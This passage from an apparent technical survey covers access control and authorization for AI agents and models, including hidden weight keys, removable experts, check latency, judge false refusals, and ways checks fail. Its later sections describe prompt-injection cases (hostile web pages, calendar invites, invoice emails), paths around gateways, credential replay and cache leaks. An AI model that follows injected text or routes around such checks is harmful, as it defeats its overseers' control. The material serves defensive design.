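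El Feghali and colleagues trained models of 180 million and 650 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In one test, the model memorized all the facts in 400 invented biographies in its keyed arrangement but could recall none of them in its public arrangement. In another, its Spanish improved only in the keyed arrangement. The key for the smaller model was less than 6 kilobytes, 1/560 the size of an adapter that performed about as well.

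They then looked for ways to recover the biographies without the full key. Fine-tuning the public arrangement on half of them did not reveal the other half. Applying part of the key was almost useless until the attacker had more than 90% of it. A simple statistical test could partly identify which parameters the key moves, but not where they go.

The fine-tuning test is informative about stored facts, because an attacker cannot infer one invented person's salary from another's. Skills are different, because anyone can fine-tune the public arrangement on Spanish text to make it write Spanish, and no secret arrangement would prevent that. El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof and did not test a systematic search for the swaps. If the key leaks, the developer cannot revoke it, because the weights it unlocks are already public.

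| Scheme | What authorization changes | Do the restricted parameters run without it? | Does it protect published weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SudoLM | How the model answers | Yes | Probably not, since fine-tuning has unlocked similar models |
| Policy-Masked Private Experts | Which experts the router can choose | No | No, since users can delete the mask |
| FlexOlmo | Which experts the model includes | No | Only if the owner withholds the expert |
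| Secret arrangement | The order of about 5% of the parameters | Yes, in the public order | It resisted the few attacks tried so far |

### Why a blocked module does not mean a missing ability

Huang and Singh warn operators not to present a denial as proof that a user cannot get the model to do something. Their mask covers two layers, but the rest of the network runs on every request and learned from a huge range of text before the private experts existed. On the tasks similar to the training data, the public experts already succeeded 56% of the time. The count of private calls would still have been zero if the public experts had succeeded every time.

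For a paid feature or a newspaper's archive, it may be enough that the private part did not run. If the worry is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the operator needs to know what the remaining network can do, including after someone tries to restore that ability.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave a network a separate module for each restricted subject from the start of training. Text on a restricted subject always trained that subject's module and only sometimes trained the shared parameters. They then removed a module and compared the remaining network with a model trained on data from which the restricted text had been filtered out. They also fine-tuned both on about half a million tokens of that text to see how much of the ability returned. In tests on subjects such as virology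 and cybersecurity, the network without the module regained about as little ability as the model trained on filtered data, and much less than models whose developers had tried to erase the knowledge after training.

Their smallest experiment shows why even filtering the training text may not remove an ability. They scored each model by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict a given kind of text equally well. On children's stories about deadlines, a model that had seen no such stories still scored 65%, and a network with the relevant module removed scored 61%. Both had presumably learned most of what they needed from other stories. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an earlier study of the same general approach, dealt with this overlap when removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Its stricter comparison model was trained without articles on biology, medicine,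 chemistry or the environment.

In most existing models, dangerous knowledge is already mixed with everything else. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move it into new experts that the developer can then delete. Their training uses a mask much like Huang and Singh's. The mask hides the new experts whenever the model trains on general text, so the original experts learn to work without them. Text on the dangerous subject trains only the new experts, and the original experts' knowledge of it gradually fades. Because some of that knowledge remains, and some is in shared parts of the model that this training doesn't change, Jin and colleagues use a conventional method for erasing knowledge after the deletion.

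On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, a Qwen model scored 83.2% before Jin and colleagues' procedure and 32.4% afterwards; guessing would give about 25%. Further training on ordinary text raised the score to 42.8%. With the best conventional method they compared, the model scored 44.1%, rising to 78.3% after the same training. But their procedure keeps the removable experts attached during the further training and deletes them at the end, so the experts can absorb some of the returning knowledge. Someone who downloads the finished model and trains it further will not have those experts, so more of the knowledge might come back.

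## How much do the checks cost?

Every check delays the call it applies to. A fixed check, such as verifying a signature, can take a fraction of a millisecond, while a language model takes about a second to judge whether a call is acceptable. Whether a check is fixed or model-based therefore affects speed far more than which credential format it uses. Checks can also wrongly refuse calls, and somebody has to keep their rules up to date.

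### Measured times

Prakash and Zhou timed the credentials they designed, and Jin and colleagues timed their secrets broker, CapSeal. Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, timed a process for writing software in which an agent needs a signed approval token before each task can run. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, applied one policy at four places in a system called Oathpost. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline of checks that includes a language model as judge.

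| Check | Measured on | What the added time covers | Baseline | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIP, one token | Apple M3 Max | Verifying a single-call token, in Rust | None | 0.049 ms |
| AIP, one HTTP call | Apple M3 Max, with both ends on the same machine | Creating and verifying the token | 0.301 ms | 0.22 ms |
| AIP, live run with two agents | Apple M3 Max, calling Gemini 2.5 Flash | Creating, delegating and verifying the token | 2,747 ms | 2.35 ms |
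| Certificate bound to an agent's tools | Apple M2 | Signatures, hash of the tool list, log entry | 50–500 ms (assumed) | 0.62 ms |
| The same certificate with privacy-preserving signatures | Apple M2 | Making or verifying one proof | 0.097 ms with ordinary signatures | 12–15 ms |
| CapSeal, web request | Local server | The broker's checks, with no model calls | 0.160 ms | 0.149 ms |
| CapSeal, remote command | Local server, connection already open | The broker's checks, with no model calls | 7.470 ms | 0.208 ms |
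| Governed software process | Test setup with placeholders for all models | Checks, log entries and checkpoints for one task | 3,000 ms (assumed) | 33.3 ms |
| Oathpost | One laptop | Whole decision, including a log entry | None | 39.5–91.8 ms |
| Model judge | GPT-4o-mini, through OpenAI's servers | Verdict and a one-sentence reason | Under 1 ms | 966 ms |

The rows cover different work on different machines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. For example, AIP's 0.049 ms excludes logging, and the 33.3 ms for the software process excludes the models that review the agent's work. AIP's live-run figure averages only ten repetitions.

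### Signatures, disks and networks

Checking one ordinary signature took about 0.033 ms on Zhou's machine, so lengthening a delegation chain adds little time. Prakash's Rust program verified a chained token in 0.188 ms with no delegations and 0.745 ms with five. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), the median time rose from 1.1 ms to 3.0 ms when messages also carried evidence of the delegations behind them, and to 5.1 ms when each hop authenticated its request as well.

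Privacy makes the checks slower. With Zhou's privacy-preserving signatures, proving selected facts from a certificate took 14.7 ms and verifying the proof took 13.8 ms, so a call that needs a fresh proof waits about 28.5 ms.

Logging often takes longer than the check itself. It accounted for 0.448 ms of Zhou's 0.62 ms, and for 91% of the 10 ms the controls added to a live one-minute run with five agents. Logging is much slower when the program waits until the entry is safely on disk. In the *Governance Architecture* pipeline, an entry took less than 0.01 ms without waiting and 4.1 ms with waiting, which rose to 16.5 ms when other writes were competing for the disk. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports complete decisions, including two database writes, in 0.006–0.030 ms, which suggests that its gateway did not wait. A system that doesn't wait can lose its latest entries in a crash, and those may be the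 ones an investigator needs.

Starting a new program for every check can take longer than the signature and the log entry combined. *CATP* (2026) measured a hook, a small program that a coding agent runs before each tool call. It took 142–145 ms even when there was no policy to check. In *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a decision took 174 ms on the local machine and 53 ms on a hosted service. The local decisions were slow mostly because each one started a Python process. The hosted figure excludes network time between the caller and the service. A local program that stayed running would probably be faster than both.

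The time a check takes also depends on where it is made. All four of Shaw's routes led to the same decision service, which runs two policy engines and writes a log entry before it answers. The median time was 39.5 ms for a wrapper inside the agent's own process and 91.8 ms for a separate MCP gateway, so most of the 52 ms difference must come from the route.

### Asking a second model

In the *Governance Architecture* pipeline, checking a token took less than 0.1 ms and setting up a sandbox took 1.1 ms. The model judge took 966 ms of a median total of 980 ms. *Parallax* (2026) found a similar gap, with less than 1 ms for fixed rules and 2,089 ms for a judgement by Claude Haiku 4.5. One in twenty of those judgements took longer than 3,379 ms.

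Some designs call a model many times. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared safeguards for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Safeguards that used only fixed rules added almost no time to an episode, and small models trained for the purpose added 0.12–0.60 seconds. Designs that used language models to interpret rules, reason about each action or debate the instruction added 7.6–22.8 seconds.

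A design's measured delay can vary with which parts the researchers time. Jin and colleagues rebuilt the fixed part of CaMeL, which plans a task as a program of tool calls, and ran it without any models. It added 0.232 ms to a web request. *ToolFence* (2026) timed CaMeL with its models, and the average task took 81.7 seconds, compared with 6.3 seconds for an unprotected agent.

Much of a judge's time goes into writing its answer. In the *Governance Architecture* tests, limiting one judge's answer to 10 tokens instead of 50 cut its median time from 1,981 ms to 303 ms, and it caught almost as many attacks. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a model that explained its verdicts took 1.57 seconds per step, while another that wrote about three tokens took 0.15 seconds. The longer answer can still save time overall, because a person settling a doubtful case can start from the explanation instead of the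 full record.

Developers can also reserve the model for calls that fixed rules cannot settle. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) needed its judge for only 3.1% of decisions. Each judgement took 1.2 seconds, but the delay averaged 0.073 seconds per task, compared with 2.4 seconds if the judge had reviewed every decision. *ToolFence* consults a model only when a call departs from the expected plan, and its tasks averaged 10.3 seconds. In Claude Code, Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside the project without a model check, because the user can review those edits through version control. The model still checks shell commands and web fetches.

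### Forty tool calls

Suppose the research assistant makes 40 tool calls for one request, one after another, and each call waits for one check. At AIP's 0.22 ms per call, the checks add 8.8 ms, which no user would notice. A model judge that takes one second per call adds 40 seconds. If the judge reviewed only 3.1% of the calls, it would add about 1.2 seconds per request on average.

The two checks cannot replace each other, because a signature does not show whether fetching a particular page makes sense for a question about battery prices.

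Model judgements also use tokens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that the company would stop charging users on its individual and Team plans for the tokens its model check uses.

### The same check in 48 layers

Checks inside a neural network can add up even faster, because the network runs again for every token it writes. Nobody has published a measurement of this case, so the following numbers are illustrative. Assume that a model takes 20 ms per token and has 48 layers, that each layer makes its own 0.05 ms check, and that the checks cannot overlap with other work. The extra time per token is

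48 × 0.05 ms = 2.4 ms,

or 12% of the original 20 ms. A 500-token answer would take 1.2 seconds longer. Checking once at the start of the request would add 0.05 ms to the whole answer.

Huang and Singh's private experts use the lower-overhead arrangement, because the layers apply a mask that depends on a single check of the caller's permission. But a credential revoked mid-answer still works until the answer ends, about 10 seconds in this example.

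### Percentages that depend on a slow model

Developers often report the time a check takes as a percentage of the whole call, which makes almost any check look fast next to a slow model. AIP's check takes 0.22 ms, which is 74% of a local call that takes 0.301 ms. In the live run, it took 2.35 ms, more than ten times as long, but this was only 0.086% of the total because Gemini took 2.7 seconds.

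Prifti and colleagues calculated the 1.1% by dividing their 33.3 ms by an assumed three-second model call. If the model answered in 0.3 seconds, the share would be 11%. Zhou's figure of 0.1–1.2% similarly assumes a tool call of 50–500 ms.

A slow start, like a slow model, can make the percentage overhead of checks look small. *Cartograph* (2026) reports an overhead of 0.8% for a gateway that adds 5 ms, but every test call also spent about 650 ms starting the tool server and connecting to it. If an operator kept the server running, calls would be much faster and the same 5 ms would be a much larger share of the total time. In CapSeal's tests, which involved no model, the checks nearly doubled the time of a quick web request but added less than 3% to a remote command.

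Model judges are still slow, both in absolute terms and relative to the agents they check. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, the judge that explained its verdicts took about 1.6 seconds per step, or 42% of the agent's 3.75 seconds.

### Refused calls and interrupted tasks

A wrong refusal can cost more than any of these delays, because it may stop the task. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* compared several judges on 457 malicious and 464 legitimate calls. The results in English included:

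| Judge | Median time | Attacks blocked | Legitimate calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.50 seconds | 94.3% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.16 seconds | 98.5% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.13 seconds | 95.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with GPT-4o-mini reviewing its refusals | 3.00 seconds | 92.6% | 6.7% |

The pair of judges refused about half as many legitimate calls as GPT-4o-mini alone, but it was slower and missed more attacks. Its median time would probably be lower in normal use, because the second judge reviews only calls that the first one blocks, and half of these test calls were attacks.

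When attacks are rare, most refusals are mistakes. If 100 of 10,000 calls were attacks, GPT-4o-mini would block about 95 of them and refuse about 1,218 legitimate calls, so 93% of its refusals would be wrong. The pair would be wrong in 88% of its refusals. These are small models, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so a current judge might do considerably better. GPT-4o-mini also generated the test calls, which may have inflated its results.

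Requiring more reviewers to approve a task blocks more bad tasks but also more good ones. Prifti and colleagues simulated three reviewers who were each right half the time. When all three had to approve, the system let through 1.6% of bad tasks but refused 87.6% of good ones. When one approval was enough, it let through 10.5% of bad tasks and refused 52.5% of good ones.

An agent can sometimes recover from a refusal if it knows the reason. Ma and colleagues reran 70 attacked tasks in which MetaPermit had refused calls. The agent completed 42 when it received an explanation, 37 when it was told only that the call had been denied, and 35 when it received no message. The differences are small, but an explanation adds almost no overhead. It also made repeated refusals less common, which saves tokens.

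If Claude Code keeps trying blocked actions, it eventually asks the user for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Software can handle its part of such a request quickly. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a gateway took 3.5 ms to answer a call that needed approval and 3.4 ms to verify the approval. These times exclude the person's decision, which could take hours if the agent is working overnight.

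Resource limits can also interrupt work. AgentCgroup's memory limits made one batch of tasks take almost seven times as long, and Bounded Autonomy completed fewer tasks than its comparison agent under the strongest attacks.

### Keeping the rules up to date

None of the measured times includes the time people spend maintaining the rules. Zhou's certificate takes 0.62 ms to check, but it becomes invalid when the agent's tools change, so a team that updates its tools every week must authorize the new set every week.

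General rules like those of Ma and colleagues need fewer changes. But a security requirement that MetaPermit's five questions don't cover would still require adding a question and changing the rules that depend on it.

People also write broad rules to save effort. Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had approved whole classes of commands to see fewer prompts. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores the broadest of these approvals, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the model check. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of approvals to ignore will always be incomplete.

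Rules that suit one kind of work can harm another. Prifti and colleagues found that a general process encouraging agents to write detailed specifications made them worse at fixing bugs. They replaced it with one that passed on the bug report unchanged and rejected repairs that altered too much code. For new features, they wrote nearly opposite rules, which reject incomplete work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the share of tasks agents solved was 14–22 percentage points higher when a program enforced the bug-fixing process than when they received only the task. Giving agents the same process as written instructions brought no improvement.

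## How can the checks fail or be evaded?

A check can work as designed and still fail to prevent harm if a component's harmful call bypasses it or uses a stolen credential. The right defence depends on the weakness and partly on why the component made the call.

### Hostile text and a component's own goals

The search worker might request the user's private files from the memory store because it read a web page containing instructions to do so. An outsider is then using the worker's authority. A system that labels text by its source can trace the request back to the page and refuse it.

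The worker could also make the same request without any attacker, because the user's files are a sensible place to look if it has found no battery price for 2019. A rule about untrusted text would not stop this request, since no untrusted text prompted it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that the way developers train models is another reason to keep the check outside them. Training rewards a model for scoring well on a measure that only approximates what people want, and some models learn to score well in ways that defeat the measure's purpose. A model's goals are therefore a poor guide to what its user authorized.

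A gateway that compares each call with the worker's rights would refuse the request in both cases, because the comparison doesn't involve motive. But a component pursuing its task may respond to a refusal by trying another route, which makes any gap in coverage more serious. Explaining a refusal helped agents finish their tasks in MetaPermit's tests, but it could also help such a component find a gap.

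Some failures occur without an attacker or a component trying to evade the checks. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests of programs that shorten an agent's conversation when it grows too long. On average, these programs kept only 17% of the user's constraints. If the user tells the assistant not to email anyone and that sentence is removed, the planner can break the rule because it is no longer in the planner's context. Extracting the constraints separately and keeping them in the context preserved most of them. A rule enforced in the gateway would not depend on the planner's context.

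### Seven requirements

*Authorization Architectures* draws on 89 sources to propose seven requirements, each of which answers a kind of failure. It also rates how well ten families of mechanism meet them:

| Requirement | What it means in the research assistant | Best rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The memory store can trace a request through the search worker and planner to the user | Substantial |
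| Explicit delegation | The planner states what the worker may do, for which task and until when | Substantial |
| Attenuation | The worker cannot give a helper more rights than it has | Complete |
| Limits on combined actions | The planner cannot combine permitted reads to learn or reveal something outside the task | Partial |
| Validity in time | Cancelling the request also ends the worker's rights | Substantial |
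| Enforcement at each call | An independent program can refuse the call | Complete |
| Tamper-resistant records | No component can alter the log of its own calls | Substantial |

"Complete" means only that a mechanism does everything it is designed to do, which may be narrow. Sandboxes received that rating for enforcement because they control every effect on the host machine, but a sandbox cannot determine whether the user wanted a particular email sent. The ratings are also judgements by two people, who worked independently and at first disagreed on nine of the 70.

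Limits on combined actions are the least developed, and no family of mechanisms rates above "partial" for them. *Authorization Architectures* also applies the requirements to an MCP server with OAuth 2.1, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and a hypothetical workflow between two companies. None of them limits combined actions or narrows rights from one agent to the next. In all three, calls carry a credential but no machine-checkable description of the task.

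### A path that skips the check

If the code runner and the memory store share a disk, a program in the code runner might open the private files directly, without sending a request through the gateway. A similar failure occurred inside a neural network when an adapter kept running after Huang and Singh switched it off.

The main defence is to give components no route around the gateway. The code runner gets its own disk and no network access, and only the gateway holds the credentials for the memory store. The memory store should refuse any call that does not come from the gateway.

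Where the check stands also affects what it can judge. *Authorization Architectures* follows a calendar assistant whose user wants a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. The right decision is to refuse the email, but not every checkpoint has the information to make it:

| Position of the check | What it can see | What it misses |
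|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | The tool's name and arguments | Where the arguments came from, and any call that a sub-agent makes directly |
| Around the email tool | The recipient | Whether the user asked for this email |
| At the email service | A valid credential and an outside recipient | The task |
| In the program that coordinates the agents | The task and the source of each argument | Calls that do not pass through that program |

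Only the coordinating program can tell whether the user requested this email, but it can't catch a call that bypasses it. Only the email service can catch such a call, so a careful designer would put checks in both places.

Many systems have rules that no check enforces. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. The study found that 84% to 96% of the security rules in those files had no matching control in the surrounding software. Even where controls exist, operators can't easily be sure they have found every route a forbidden call could take. They can test the known routes by making forbidden calls from each component and confirming that they fail. No standard yet requires every call in every agent framework to pass through an independent check.

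### A valid credential used for the wrong purpose

The compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing file had permission to write to it, and agents can misuse valid permissions in a similar way over several steps. In an example from *Authorization Architectures*, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential from a known caller, so it makes the payment.

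Passing a capability along with the request would prevent this, because the finance sub-agent would receive a right to read invoices but not to make payments. Another defence is to suspend an agent's right to make changes once it has read untrusted content, until a person or a fixed rule restores that right. The research assistant would then need new authorization to save its note after reading the web, which is safer but tiresome.

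Some defences depend on knowing the source of a text, but that information is often lost when a model rewrites the text. Shah and Kathrotia report that in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, merging old memories dropped the limits on how agents could use them. An agent could therefore later retrieve a sentence from a web page as if it were a plain fact. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the unauthorized actions that resulted from losing these limits.

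If a summary is labeled with the lowest trust level of anything that went into it, one untrusted web page can make the planner's whole history untrusted and block legitimate work. Summarizing trusted and untrusted text separately avoids this. Labels written as ordinary text are also easy to fake. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to have the software match each result to the call that produced it and ignore any claim in the result about its origin.

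Users can also become confused deputies. If they see only "Allow this action?", they cannot tell whose request they are approving. *Authorization Architectures* recommends showing them the arguments, the data involved and the sources that influenced the request, and letting them approve something narrower.

### Stolen and replayed credentials

Another program might find a copy of the search worker's credential in a log and present it to the memory store. The copy is useless by itself if the store requires callers to prove that they hold the matching private key. *MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory store for AI agents that goes further and ties each credential to one encrypted connection. A stolen credential does not work on any other connection, even before it expires.

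Neither method helps if an attacker controls the search worker, because the attacker can then make whatever calls they want with the worker's own key and connection. Only the limits on the worker's rights would contain the damage.

Replay can also happen by accident. If the user approves buying one market report and the connection times out, the planner may send the order again with the same approval. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording how many times the system has acted on each approval, so the gateway can refuse the second order.

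Expiry times are a rough defence because a credential can outlast a short task or expire halfway through a long one. *Authorization Architectures* suggests also limiting how many times a credential can be used, and cancelling rights when the task ends or changes. It found no settled way to cancel everything that depends on a withdrawn right, including sub-agents' rights, stored copies of data, and calls waiting to run.

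### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

The planner may read private files, and the search worker may send queries to the web. Neither action breaks a rule, but together they can reveal the contents of a file to whoever runs the search engine.

Combining data from several reads can also reveal information that no single source contains. Researchers have studied this problem in databases for decades. For example, a system that refuses to show anyone's salary may still report averages, and someone who compares a department's average with and without one employee can work out that employee's pay. An agent with access to a calendar, emails, contacts and location can draw far more varied conclusions. The usual database protections, such as adding random noise to totals, don't transfer well to an agent that combines several tools in ordinary language.

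Existing systems block some known combinations. SEAgent searches for forbidden patterns in the flow of information, and Parkinson and colleagues propose a ceiling that rules out certain sets of rights. A general limit would have to compare everything the agent has learned with what the task needs, and nobody has shown how to compute that. The limit could also make the assistant much less useful, since combining sources is most of what a research assistant does.

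Designers can at least look for dangerous combinations before they deploy a system. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes measuring how far apart two resources are in an organization:

distance = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole organization at depth 0. *F* runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Suppose the user's system has one branch for public research and another for personal data. The smallest unit that contains both the battery notes and the private files is the whole system, so *D* = 0. If the private files have *F* = 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.875. Two ordinary notes in the research branch have *D* = 1 and *F* = 1, so their distance is 0.125.

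The method then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads and the greatest distance between what the first can write and what the second can read reaches a chosen threshold. Agents that can message each other also count as connected, with a distance based on everything the two may do. If the search worker may write battery notes and the planner may read both the notes and the private files, a threshold of 0.5 produces an arrow from the worker to the planner. The arrow shows that the worker might influence a component with access to the private files, even though the worker has no right to them itself.

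An arrow in Parisel's analysis indicates exposure but does not show that any data moved. The analysis runs at design time and blocks nothing, so someone still has to decide whether to add an approval step or remove an access right. The threshold for flagging a pair of agents is also a matter of judgement, and a low one could flag nearly every pair in a large company.

### Use that nobody counts

If the search worker can reach a second model without going through the gateway, the budget ledger will omit those calls and overstate the remaining budget. The defence, as with any unchecked path, is to block every route that bypasses the gateway.

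A counter can also lose its record of usage. Agent software often lets the system undo steps that went wrong, partly by deleting them from the session's history. If that history held the token count, undoing ten steps would restore tokens that the provider had already billed. Shah and Kathrotia therefore keep approvals and the log in a separate store that no agent can change. Budgets that never refill, like those of Chen and colleagues, need the same protection.

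In that store, each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so anyone who deletes or edits an entry breaks the chain. This reveals tampering, but not events that the software never recorded. Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged channels as an open problem, along with floods of events that overwhelm the log. When the log is full, an operator can stop the agents, which gives an attacker a way to interrupt the work, or let the agents continue unrecorded. Stopping is safer for agents that spend money.

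Current logs often lack the information needed to check rules about sequences of events. When researchers ran existing recordings of agents through a program that checks such rules, they found few records of approvals and no timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action.

### Leaks through caches and timing

Components that share hardware can affect each other without calling each other. A model server caches intermediate results for text it has processed so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. Suppose the planner reads a private file and the system then undoes that step. The text disappears from the conversation, but if the intermediate results stay in the cache, they can still influence the next answer.

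Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of seven families of open models in which such leftovers changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. None of the requests contained the discarded text, so a gateway inspecting them would have found nothing wrong. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Restoring a copy saved before the step also worked, without clearing everything. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session open while the agent undoes its steps. Customers of a remote provider may be unable to find out whether the provider's server does this.

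Encrypted traffic also leaks information, because its timing and size remain visible. A burst of large replies from the memory store could reveal that the planner has started a big task. MemTrust pads its messages and processes updates at a fixed rate, using dummy updates when there are no real ones. It also adds decoy searches, and one decoy per search doubles the computing work. Zhou and colleagues concede that the timing of disk access can still show roughly how much data is in use, and that someone who watched for long enough might tell searches from background maintenance. Even seL4's proof of confidentiality does not cover timing. Separate machines would remove most of these leaks, but at a much higher cost.

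### What hardware attestation proves

All these defences fail if an attacker controls the trusted base. A memory store on a rented server, for instance, depends on a cloud provider whose staff might read its data or replace its program. Hardware attestation lets the planner check what is running there before it sends anything:

1. The server's processor runs the memory store in a protected area and encrypts that area's memory, so the server's own operating system cannot read it.
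2. The processor computes a hash of the code that it loaded there.
3. It signs the hash with a key that is tied to the individual chip and that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The planner verifies the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. If they match, it opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

MemTrust includes the access policy in the hash. If an administrator edits a rule, the hash changes and clients refuse to connect. The server could also try to restore an old copy of the data, such as one from before the user deleted a note. To detect this, MemTrust computes a single hash that depends on all the stored data and stores it where the server cannot roll it back. The whole check takes 150–250 ms and runs once per connection.

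A successful check proves that a genuine chip is running exactly the expected code and rules, but not that the code is free of bugs or that the rules are sensible. For example, an unmodified memory store will still send private files to a planner that has permission to read them, even if the planner is following instructions from a hostile web page.

The trusted base also remains large. It no longer includes the cloud provider's staff or software, but it does include the chip, a Linux kernel, a Python interpreter and roughly 20,000 lines of MemTrust's own code. MemTrust keeps the master keys in a smaller, more privileged part of about 4,500 lines. An attacker who took over the Python part could not steal those keys or forge an attestation, but could presumably read the notes being processed there. The MemTrust paper mentions penetration tests but does not give their results, so the case for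 its security rests on the design.

### Checking behaviour instead of code

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the hijacked planner by studying agents on supercomputers, where many users share storage and an agent usually has all the rights of the person who started it. An agent that follows instructions hidden in a data file still has a valid login and permissions. It can also send data out through its encrypted connection to a language model, because the system has to allow that connection.

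The AEGIS system checks each agent's actions against a signed profile, which lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent's task requires and how much data it may send. Small programs in the kernel record the agent's actions, and every second a collector signs the record and sends it to a central verifier. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent, cuts its access to shared files, suspends it or ends the job. The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes a file and another soon reads it, although their profiles do not allow them to share data, AEGIS raises an alert. This comparison detects one kind of forbidden combination that checks on single agents cannot.

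AEGIS caught all four kinds of attack in the tests, in three trials of each. The best of the four simpler defences caught two. But the team designed the attacks as well as the defence. When they removed any one of four specialized checks, AEGIS missed only the matching attack, so the results give little evidence about attacks that nobody planned for. AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 legitimate actions, but a false-alarm rate of several percent could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

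The verifier also acts only after a violation has occurred. With reports every second, the typical delay was half a second, during which 50 to 519 bytes left the system. Losing that much of a large research dataset would matter little, but a secret key can fit in 32 bytes. More frequent reports shorten the delay but use more processor time. For data as sensitive as a key, a gateway that blocks the call beforehand is better.

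Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS cannot detect a violation if the profile has no rule against it. It also relies on a trustworthy kernel, collector and job scheduler. Hardware attestation could help by showing that the collector's code is unmodified, but someone would still need to write the profile carefully.

### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

Signed credentials and attestation reports are reliable only if nobody can forge a signature. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, working separately and testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Because the flaws are mathematical, fixing a program's code will not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum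 computers.

The companies will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Operators therefore cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect signatures or only other uses of cryptography, such as encryption. US agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027.

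If a signature scheme failed, an attacker could forge the signature of the user's system and write a new credential with any holder, rights and expiry date. Attenuation would not prevent this, because the attacker would start a new chain instead of widening the rights in an old one. Every service that checks credentials offline would accept the forgery. A service that looks up random strings in a table would not have this weakness, although it would still need a secure connection.

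Signatures are easier to replace than encryption in one respect, because a forged credential works only while some service still accepts the old scheme. Someone who records encrypted messages today may be able to read them years later. Signed logs are an exception, because a forger could produce entries with old dates. Operators can protect existing logs by signing them again under a new standard before the old one fails.

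The sensible preparation is to list every place where a system relies on signatures and make sure that its keys and algorithms can be changed. The new signatures are also much longer. A signature from ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common current scheme, so a chain with three signatures would add more than 7 kilobytes to every request. Newer designs can also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack from July that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production system, but a credential format that supported only HAWK would have been hard to fix.
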